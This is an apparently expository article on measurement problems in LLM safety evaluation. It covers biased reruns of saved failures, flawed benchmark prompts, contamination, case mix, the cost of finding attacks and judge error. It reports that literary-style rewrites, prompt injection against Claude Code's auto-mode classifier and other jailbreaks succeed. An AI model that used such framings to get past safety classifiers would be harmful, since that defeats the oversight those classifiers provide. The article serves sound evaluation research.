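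Random variation in A's responses makes this worse. If A fails half the time on 200 of the 1,000 candidates and never on the other 800, one run over all of them produces about 100 failures. If B is an exact copy of A, it will fail on about 50 of those 100 prompts. B then looks twice as safe as A, which failed on all 100.

A fresh run would help, but it matters what is fresh:

| Expected failures per 100 | Model A | An exact copy of A | A model with unrelated weaknesses |
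|---|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts, with A's original responses | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Saved prompts, with new responses from A | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 new prompts drawn at random from the 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Generating new responses to the saved prompts removes the effect of luck, but the comparison is still biased against A because the set consists of prompts that A handles poorly. A fair comparison of all three models requires a new draw of prompts.

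The size of the drop in A's score depends on how consistently the model fails. If f is the overall failure rate and r is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, the expected failure rate on a rerun of the saved prompts is

f + (1 − f)r.

With f at 10%, the rerun rate is 10% if failures are pure chance (r = 0) and 100% if the same prompts always fail (r = 1). Temperature can change the rerun rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many responses from Llama 2 to each of 100 prompts and found that the average failure rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the failures spread over more prompts, many of which had only a small chance of failing. Prompts saved after a single failure should therefore fail again less often at high temperatures.

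Choosing an attack by its results creates the same problem. Suppose testers try 20 versions of an attack on 100 prompts, and each version truly works 10% of the time. If the results are independent, the best version will appear to work on about 16 of the 100. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack's success rate on the prompts used to tune it from its success rate on new prompts.

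Saved failures are still the right material for checking whether a fix worked, but they are poor evidence about anything else, particularly once developers have used them. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that a model can become "seemingly safe" on an unchanged benchmark as developers fix its responses to the prompts that used to cause trouble. If A's developer fixed only the responses to those 100 prompts, the score would go from 100 failures to none, regardless of how A behaved on other prompts.

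### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

A prompt may also not belong in the test at all. In educational testing, content validity is how well the items on a test represent the subject it should cover. For a set of harmful requests, this requires at least that a model would be doing something wrong by answering them.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a set of 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 categories from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without a jailbreak, the reported failure rates ranged from 31% for one version of Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, and in some categories they reached 80% to 94%. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were flawed. One of the "adult content" prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which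 no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

The "political activities" category had an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared its ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and no violation for two. A model that complied with all ten would therefore score 100%, even though only one of its responses clearly violated the policy.

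Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and district when asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents. It requested more information when asked for policy proposals for a candidate. It refused the only prompt that was a clear violation.

These verdicts are one team's reading of a vague rule. The policy forbids "facilitating" campaigning as well as doing it, which is why so many prompts ended up in the middle group. The ten prompts were not a random sample of the 160, so the proportions may not hold for the other 150. The finding still undermines the category score, because a reader who saw only the 80% would have assumed that all ten prompts asked for real violations.

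Politics seems to be difficult for other benchmarks too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether benchmarks that share a harm category rank models similarly on it. If the benchmarks measure fraud well, two benchmarks' fraud rankings should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for fraud and another harm. This held in only four of ten categories. Fraud and adult content did comparatively well, while privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. Differences between the benchmarks' judges may have contributed to the disagreement.

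Stanford AIMS Lab recommends writing a specification before any prompts. It would list the categories of attack, the minimum number of prompts in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the rules for scoring. Someone would still have to decide what counts as lobbying, but they would have to do so before the scores came in.

### Small subsets and repetitive prompts

Researchers often test only part of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger sets, to save computing time, concentrate on harder examples or leave out bad prompts. In many cases the papers described the selection poorly or not at all. This matters because a random subset chosen to save computing time only reduces precision, whereas favouring "hard" prompts selects on the outcome if the researchers identified them by watching models fail.

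Medical research gives a rough idea of how much such choices distort results. In the 2006 follow-up, studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had diagnostic odds ratios about 50% higher than those that did. Lijmer and colleagues found odds ratios 1.4 times as high in studies that did not describe their patients as in those that did. Omitting the description can't itself make a test look better, so it is presumably a sign of other weaknesses.

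Beyer and colleagues also criticize the prompts. Those in AdvBench and XSTest are mostly short, repetitive, single requests in English. Some AdvBench prompts ask about drugs that are illegal in only some places, so a developer could reasonably allow an answer that the benchmark counts as a failure. Beyer and colleagues would restrict jailbreak sets to content that most or all developers consider harmful. That would make comparisons between developers fairer, but it would leave out harms on which developers disagree.

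They mainly recommend running the full benchmark instead of a subset. When that takes too many resources, they ask the makers of new benchmarks to define a small official subset in advance, so that everyone who needs 50 prompts uses the same 50. Without a shared subset, each later team loses some of the saving because it has to rerun older methods on its own selection before it can compare results.

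### Public prompts and training data

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how newly published benchmarks soon turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which developers then collect from the web as training data. Even restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's outputs. Safety prompts can also get in because developers need examples of harmful requests to teach models to refuse, and published test sets are a convenient source.

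The natural check is to compare results on public prompts with results on new ones, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* did for request filters. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop of 57.2 percentage points was the largest it reported, and the smallest was 6.5. But about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, against only ten of the 145 new ones, and a filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless ones right. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out roughly how the filters did on harmful prompts alone:

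| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and about as large as reported. LlamaGuard's reported drop of 26 points nearly disappears, because the filter caught few harmful prompts of either kind. But even Qwen3Guard's drop does not prove contamination, because the new prompts were also subtler.

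Other comparisons have the same weakness. *SDEval* (2025) altered public prompts for models that handle both images and text. Safety rates fell, and the paper suggests that the originals had leaked into training, but the alterations also made the prompts harder. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), five models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4, refused fewer than 70% of newly generated prompts after scoring at least 93% on an established leaderboard. The paper attributes this gap to the leaderboard score rather than to leakage, because the score averaged tests of whether a model refuses with tests of whether a filter flags its output.

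Isolating leakage requires public and private prompts that are equally hard, and the simplest way to get them is to split one pool at random before publishing any of it. AILuminate's design splits its prompts this way into a practice set that developers can obtain and an official set that stays confidential. If a model's true failure rate were 10% on both, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.8 percentage points between two independent sets of 12,000 prompts. With two sets of 100, it could easily produce a difference of eight points, so a small private set can reveal only severe overfitting.

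Held-out prompts can still be public. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled several public datasets, removed near-duplicates, and reserved 2,000 prompts for the final test of a method that makes models safer. The method was developed without these prompts, but the models may already have been trained on them because they came from public sources.

### Why public sets remain useful

A fixed public set lets other people repeat a test and examine its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues could show what was wrong with the political prompts only because Chu and colleagues had published them. A private set with the same flaws might have gone on producing alarming scores for years. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that if prompts are replaced regularly, a change in the score may come from the new prompts. Avoiding that requires stable rules for producing prompts, calibrated difficulty and some items that stay the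 same from one round to the next.

Small sets also take less computation to run, which matters more for attacks than for plain requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one widely used automated attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model for every prompt. They accept that 50 prompts can be enough to show that a new attack works if the effect is large. They also point to work on capability tests in which 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted the score on a benchmark of more than 15,000. This result is more encouraging for small sets, but researchers would have to show that it carries over to safety tests, where developers train against known questions and attackers look for new ones.

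An evaluation can use both public and private prompts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* relies on an internal collection but adds a test on 600 public prompts, from which outsiders can recompute every measure. MLCommons publishes 1,200 prompts, a tenth of its practice set, so readers can judge the quality of prompts from the same pool as the official ones.

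## How the mix of cases changes the score

Two careful tests of one model can give very different failure rates if a larger share of the requests in one test are ones the model handles badly. This would happen even with thousands of prompts and a perfect judge.

### Mild cases and severe ones

A medical test's measured sensitivity and specificity shift with the severity and variety of the patients in the study. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and studies that compare clearly sick patients with healthy volunteers are an extreme case of it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. One of their examples was a blood test for bowel cancer, which did well in patients with advanced tumours and much worse in patients with early ones, whom doctors would most like to find.

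A test's sensitivity changes with the spectrum of patients, though not with prevalence. Suppose the clinic's swab catches 95% of heavy infections and 70% of light ones. In a hospital where 80% of infected patients have heavy infections, its sensitivity is 90%. In a school where 20% of infected pupils do, it is 75%.

Similarly, a model has a separate failure rate for each kind of request, or stratum, and the headline score is their weighted average:

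headline failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ,

where f₁ is the failure rate on requests of the first kind, w₁ is the share of such requests in the prompt set, and the shares add up to 1. The failure rates depend on the model, but the testers choose the shares.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A fails on 2% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones, while model B fails on 5% and 20%.

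| Prompt mix | Model A fails | Model B fails | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 2% | 5% | A |
| 90% plain, 10% disguised | 5.8% | 6.5% | A |
| Half and half | 21% | 12.5% | B |
| All disguised | 40% | 20% | B |

The two models tie when disguised requests make up 3/23, or about 13%, of the set. A tester with 90 plain and 10 disguised prompts could therefore reverse the expected ranking by replacing four of the plain prompts with disguised ones. The percentages in the table are true rates, so this reversal is not due to sampling error.

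Scores become more misleading when each developer chooses its own mix. If A's developer publishes 5.8% from the first mixed set and B's publishes 12.5% from the second, A appears to fail less than half as often as B, even though A would have failed on 21% of the second set.

A model that is safer on both kinds of request can still look worse if it is tested on a different mix. For example, suppose model C fails on 1% of plain requests and 15% of disguised ones, both lower rates than B's. C fails on 8% of the half-and-half set, while B fails on only 6.5% of the mostly plain set. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

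### Separate rates and a stated mix

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of prompts and failures for each type of request. Readers can then see that A is better on plain requests and B on disguised ones, which no single average can show. They can also weight each type to suit their own purpose.

Epidemiologists have long used standardisation to compare populations with a single figure. A country with many old people may have more deaths per head than a country with a younger population, even if its people are healthier at every age. Epidemiologists therefore apply each country's death rates by age to one standard population. Testers can likewise apply each model's failure rates by type of request to one stated mix of requests.

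Whoever builds a prompt set has to choose its mix of cases. A developer who wants to know how often a deployed model gives harmful help would use the mix in the model's own traffic. Someone worried about determined criminals would put far more weight on disguised requests. No mix is neutral, so it seems better to publish the scores under both mixes.

Breaking results down by type of request also shows where a result of zero failures is weak evidence. If a model refuses all 100 requests in a set, 90 plain and 10 disguised, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that mix is about 3%. Calculated separately, the bounds are 3.3% for plain requests and 26% for disguised ones. A model that failed on 20% of disguised requests would still have an 11% chance of refusing all ten.

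The test set does not need to have the same mix as the standard. Standardisation supplies the weights afterwards, so testers can include extra prompts where they need more precision. With nᵢ independent prompts in stratum i, the standard error of a standardised failure rate is

√(the sum, over all strata, of wᵢ² × fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/nᵢ).

For model A, two ways of dividing 100 prompts compare as follows:

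| Prompts tested | Standard error for the 90/10 mix | Standard error for the half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|
| 90 plain, 10 disguised | 2.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 50 plain, 50 disguised | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |

The even split is at least as precise for both mixes, except for model B on the 90/10 mix, where it is slightly less precise (2.8 points against 2.4). For model B on the other mix, it is twice as precise.

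A small prompt set can be divided into only a few useful groups. Spreading 100 prompts over ten topics and two styles leaves five per combination, and even if the model refuses all five, its failure rate could be as high as 45%. Testers should therefore divide the set where they expect failure rates to differ most.

### The same tasks in other styles

There is good evidence that style is one such place. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful tasks from AILuminate in five literary and scholarly styles, while trying to keep each task's harmful goal and hazard category the same. They ran the benchmark's 7,047 items on 31 models. Three other models voted on whether each response was unsafe, and people settled the unclear cases.

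Attacks succeeded 3.84% of the time on the original prompts and about 55% of the time on the rewritten ones, where rates ranged from 36.8% to 65.0% depending on the style. At these rates, the overall success rate would be about 9% for a set with 10% rewritten prompts and about 29% for a set with 50%.

Topic seems to have mattered much less than how the requests were written. When Galisai and colleagues grouped the results into three broad risks, the success rate was 57.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56.5% for cyberattacks and 54.7% for harmful manipulation. Narrower categories differed more, with election advice the highest at 69% on rewritten prompts. A tester who balanced the topics carefully but wrote every request plainly would still have missed most of the variation.

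Whether Anthropic's or MiniMax's models look safer seems to depend on how many of the prompts are rewritten. On rewritten prompts, Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, 16.7%, and MiniMax's came second at 29.2%. These rates were 14 and 28.9 percentage points higher than on the original prompts, which implies original rates of roughly 2.7% for Anthropic and 0.3% for MiniMax. MiniMax would therefore have the lower overall rate if fewer than about 16% of the prompts were rewritten, and Anthropic would above that share. These estimates rely on rounded figures, and the difference on original prompts is small enough that errors by the judges could affect the ranking.

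The study does not fully isolate the effect of style, because the rewritten prompts also set the model a different task, with the harmful goal hidden inside it. And because the originals come from a known benchmark, some models may have learned to refuse their particular wording. Galisai and colleagues regard that as part of the same weakness, since a model that understood the harm would refuse it in any wording. The cause matters little to someone reading a score, because low failure rates on plain requests did not carry over to the same goals in other forms.

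Moonshot AI had the largest gap of any company, at 72.5 points. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a larger gap for that company's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

Standardising to real use requires some idea of what people ask. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured the similarity of texts both by the words they contain, giving rare words more weight, and by neural embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

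| | By words | By embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity of benchmark prompts to user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary queries. This supports the worry that benchmark prompts cover a narrow range. It also means a failure rate on AdvBench is a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary conversations.

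But a gap of this kind is not in itself a defect, because most people ask chatbots for harmless things and a set of harmful requests ought to look different. Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't measure how close benchmark prompts are to real attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks that building one should come before making the existing benchmarks bigger.

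Kaur also measured distances between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). This suggests that the two benchmarks represent different mixes of cases, so a model could do better on one than the other without being inconsistent.

Text similarity is an imperfect guide to difficulty, because two prompts can use similar words and differ greatly in how often they make a model fail. For standardisation, we would need the share of attack traffic that falls into each stratum, which we can't get from text similarity.

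### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, shows how much can depend on the mix of attacks. Claude Code is a coding agent that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before many actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those it labels dangerous. The announcement reports several tests to support making auto mode the default.

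Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run one test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something that would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data.

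| System | Extra check on actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Recent Claude models | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | None | 19.03% |

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs count as independent trials and 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios do. The right figure lies between the two and depends on the design effect. The competitor's 5.83% is ambiguous in the same way, because the 42 successes behind it could have come from 42 scenarios or from as few as five.

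Without the auto mode classifier, these attacks succeeded against Claude an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. That left almost nothing for auto mode to prevent, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. OpenAI's Auto-review had more successful attacks to prevent, and it stopped more than two-thirds of them.

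How the attacks were developed also affects what the zero means. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. Anthropic notes that the attacks were therefore unfamiliar to all the tested models. This is a reasonable way to avoid tuning the test to one of them. But a real attacker would develop attacks by trying them on the current product, and none of these were developed that way, so the bounds of 0.4% and 4.1% apply to attacks developed on one model and used on another.

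Anthropic acknowledges some other limits. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, too late to include in the test.

Auto mode scored worse in other tests in the same announcement. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the study's vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and auto mode caught 89%, so it missed 11%. The safety organisation Apollo Research built synthetic attacks into records of coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

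These three figures are not strictly comparable. The 11% and the 7% depend only on the classifier, whereas a prompt injection succeeds only if the model follows it and the classifier then allows the action. Still, a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression of the product depending on which one it was.

Even the human reviewers' 13.6% catch rate is an average over a mix of cases. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their average would have been higher if the study had used only short sessions, and lower if it had used only long ones.

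The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that an outside researcher tried three variants of an attack, and each succeeded in three or four of five runs.

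Chance alone cannot explain the gap between this result and 0 of 720. If the researcher's attack worked 4.1% of the time, the higher of the two bounds, three or more successes would occur in about one in 1,600 sets of five independent runs. The researcher got such a result with all three variants. Three successes in five runs also give a 95% lower bound of 19% on that variant's success rate, far above 4.1%.

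Both results can still be correct, because they describe different attacks. If one attack in 50 in a large pool works 70% of the time and the others never work, the average success rate is 1.4%. A random draw of 72 attacks from that pool would contain no effective ones 23% of the time, and then no attack would succeed, however often the testers repeated each one. A researcher looking for an effective attack does not draw at random. Differences in software version or settings may also explain part of the gap.

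The researcher described the runs as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". That is fair, since 15 runs of a chosen attack can't show how often attacks in general succeed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed.

### Attackers who choose the mix

Standardisation works for death rates because nobody can choose their age. Attackers can choose their requests. Someone who discovers that models A and B are weak against disguised requests will send nothing else, and the failure rates that matter are then 40% and 20%. The attacker can also try again. If tries were independent, a success would take 2.5 tries on average against A and five against B. (How many tries a test allows also affects comparisons between models.)

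This suggests measuring how much effort it takes to break a model. A common American rating for safes similarly states how many minutes a safe withstood experts with tools. For AI models, the research nonprofit FAR.AI has proposed a measure in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

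Their imagined attacker has a pool of ready-made candidate attacks and goes through them in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. A candidate that survives this screening goes on to a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The estimated cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

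If a share s of candidates survives screening, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s. The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both stages. More attempts are needed when the successful candidates are near copies of each other.

In an invented example, a pool has 1,000 candidates, 5% survive the screening and 20 would pass both stages. The attacker tries 50 candidates on average, with about 13 attempts each, or roughly 640 attempts in all. If there are no near copies and each attempt costs 20 cents, the total is about $128.

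Timm and colleagues estimated costs in five domains for four models:

| Model | Estimated cost where an attack passed | Domains where none passed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | Biological |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | Biological |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | All five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | All five |

Timm and colleagues sent Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol 360 harmful requests without any attack, ten times each. Each model complied at least once with exactly one request, so plain requests would not have revealed the difference between them.

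The public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simpler figure of $58 for the price of breaking Grok 4.5 and describes an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report does not support the claim about every domain, since it records no successful attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200 for cases where no attack passed. They get this figure from the rule of three, which implies that if none of 1,000 candidates works, a search would take at least about 333 candidates on average. If they had tried ten times as many candidates without a success, this lower bound would have been about ten times higher, even though the model was the same.

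Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200, but their calculation supports only a weaker claim about the average cost. If that average were exactly $14,200, an attacker searching at random would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much, and about a 10% chance before spending $1,420.

The estimated cost also depends on the mix of candidates in the pool. Adding 1,000 useless candidates to a pool of 1,000 would nearly double it, although the model would be no harder to break. The estimates for Grok and Gemini would also be about five to eleven times as high if the attacker skipped the screening and gave every candidate the full test. The ranking of the models stayed the same in every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. They treat the dollar figures as a relative measure for anyone who lacks FAR.AI's tools, which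 seems right.

The measure only partly accounts for attackers who adapt. It assumes an attacker who keeps searching until something works, which a fixed failure rate does not capture. But this attacker never learns from the model's replies, because the first version of the leaderboard excludes attacks that adjust to the target. According to the announcement, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many working attacks as random search did for some models. The cost to an expert could therefore be well below the published figures, and the $14,200 floor does not apply to experts.

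Testers could account for attackers who adapt by hiring experts to attack the current system and recording the hours and money each spends before succeeding or giving up. That would come closest to the safe-maker's rating. But each expert's campaign would count as one trial, so even an expensive study would produce only a few data points, and its result would depend on which experts took part.

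## Errors in deciding what counts as a failure

A judge has to decide whether each attack on a model worked, and can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real failure, for example when a response opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway. It can also mark a harmless response as a failure, for example when a model mentions a dangerous topic without helping. Misses lower the judge's sensitivity, and false alarms raise its false-positive rate, which is 100% minus its specificity.

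### How the judge's errors enter the score

Let p be the model's true failure rate, S the judge's sensitivity and F its false-positive rate. A marked response is either a real failure that the judge caught, which has probability S × p, or a harmless one that it marked by mistake, which has probability F × (1 − p). On average, then,

observed rate = S × p + F × (1 − p).

Suppose a judge marks 90% of real failures (S) and 5% of harmless responses (F) as failures. In 100 responses, it would mark 5 failures on average for a model that never fails and 90 for a model that always fails. Failure rates of 0% or 100% would be rare with this judge, whatever the model. It would have a 0.6% chance of marking none of 100 harmless responses and a 0.5% chance of marking all of 50 real failures.

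The observed rate is too high when p is below F/(F + 1 − S) and too low when p is above it. For this judge the threshold is 33%, so the judge makes fairly safe models look worse than they are and very unsafe ones look better.

### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (observed rate − F)/(S − F).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. With the same judge, an observed rate of 8% corrects to (0.08 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 3.5%, so more than half of the apparent failures were probably false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the correction for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction matters most when the observed rate is low. The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, had a sensitivity of 87.1% and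 a specificity of 96.8%. For that judge, a raw rate of 5% corrects to about 2%, while a raw rate of 20% stays almost unchanged.

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, usually from a set of responses that people have labelled. If that set has m₁ real failures and m₀ harmless responses, and the test has n responses with an observed rate of q, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is

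[q(1 − q)/n + p² × S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m₀]/(S − F)².

For 8 apparent failures in 100, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points if S and F are known exactly, and 4.0 points if they are estimated from 100 labelled responses of each kind. In the second case, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 11%, so the 8 apparent failures could all be false alarms. Adding prompts shrinks only the first term, so even with unlimited prompts the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

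Nearly all of this remaining uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because most of the responses are harmless. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false-positive rate, because the study that validated the test had included only 32 uninfected people. A tester who expects few failures should therefore spend most of the labelling effort on harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between them.

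The correction can also produce impossible failure rates. With the judge above, 4 apparent failures in 100 would give a corrected rate of −1.2%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or it may mean that the judge's error rates in the test differed from those in the labelled set.

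An alternative is to have people label a random sample of the test's responses, then correct the judge's overall failure rate by the difference between its rate and theirs in that sample. Suppose a judge marks 8% of 1,000 responses as failures. In a random sample of 200 of those responses, it marks 18 (9%), while people find 7 (3.5%). The corrected rate is 8% − 5.5 points = 2.5%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends even when a judge agrees closely with people, because small consistent errors can still produce false findings. It does not divide by S − F, so it is more stable when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as long as S and F are the same in both.

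### Misses behind a clean result

None of these corrections helps much when the judge marks no failures. With F at 5%, an observed rate of zero corrects to −5.9%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case with customer-service-style transaction agents in which an automated judge marked nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

An evaluator can still put an upper bound on the true failure rate. False positives can only add to the observed rate, so the true rate is at most the bound on the observed rate divided by S. If the judge marks none of 100 responses as failures, the bound on the observed rate is 2.95%. If the judge misses 30% of real failures, the bound on the true rate is 2.95%/0.70, or about 4.2%. If it misses half, the bound is 5.9%.

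Uncertainty about S raises the bound further. If the 70% sensitivity comes from a check in which the judge caught 14 of 20 real failures, the exact 95% interval for S is 45.7% to 88.1%. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two estimates and using the lower end of that interval gives a bound of 3.62%/0.457, or 7.9%, more than twice the bound for a perfect judge.

With only 100 responses, a person can simply read them all. This removes the judge's errors, although readers make mistakes too.

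### How often safety judges are wrong

Recent studies have found very different error rates. Timm and colleagues checked the judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard on 600 responses labelled by members of its red team. The judge counted a response as a failure only if its automated scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content all passed a threshold. This strict rule produced few false alarms (8 of 354 harmless responses) but many misses (58 of 246 real failures).

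*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, found the reverse. Its annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly marked 43 of the 314 harmless responses as failures and missed only 3 of the 186 real failures. It tended to flag responses on dangerous topics even when they gave no help.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270 responses. It reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but these appear to be shares of all 270 responses. The published counts and percentages imply that the judge marked about 13% of the harmless responses as failures and missed about 13% of the real failures.

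The formula shows what each judge would do to a model's score:

| Study | Harmless responses marked | Real failures missed | Expected score if the true rate is 10% | Expected score if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 39% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | 22% | 56% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% | about 20% | about 50% |

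*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* concludes from the missed failures that its published failure rates are lower bounds. With these error rates, that would be true only for models that fail more than about half the time. For safer models, false alarms would outnumber misses, so the published rates would tend to be too high.

The judge's misses could have hidden working attacks in the leaderboard. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real failures, so an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average, below the 75% needed to pass. This may partly explain why the random search found no passing attack in biology on any model. It can't be the whole explanation, because an expert put together ten attacks that passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The judge presumably misses more failures with some attacks than with others.

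*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic of these studies. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks, and found that common safety judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as failures, so every harmless response in the sample was one that StrongREJECT had misjudged. The results show that judges do badly on difficult responses, but judges probably do much better on ordinary refusals.

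The study also shows how false alarms can change a ranking. Beyer and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of responses marked as failures that really are failures. On one small model, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request and counts as successful if any response is marked as a failure, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marked just one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors were independent, 10,000 tries on a model that never fails would produce an apparent success on 63% of requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend accounting for the judge's false-positive rate in tests with many tries and checking apparent successes by hand.

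### When the judge errs more on one model

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures failure rates of 46% and 60%. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
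| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the judge's average error rates | 38% | 62% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 50% | 50% |

On system A the judge misses more failures and raises fewer false alarms, so the measured rate is too low. On system B it does the opposite, so the measured rate is too high. Applying one average correction to both systems widens the false gap from 14 points to 23, because it divides the measured gap by S − F, here 0.6, without removing the bias that caused the gap.

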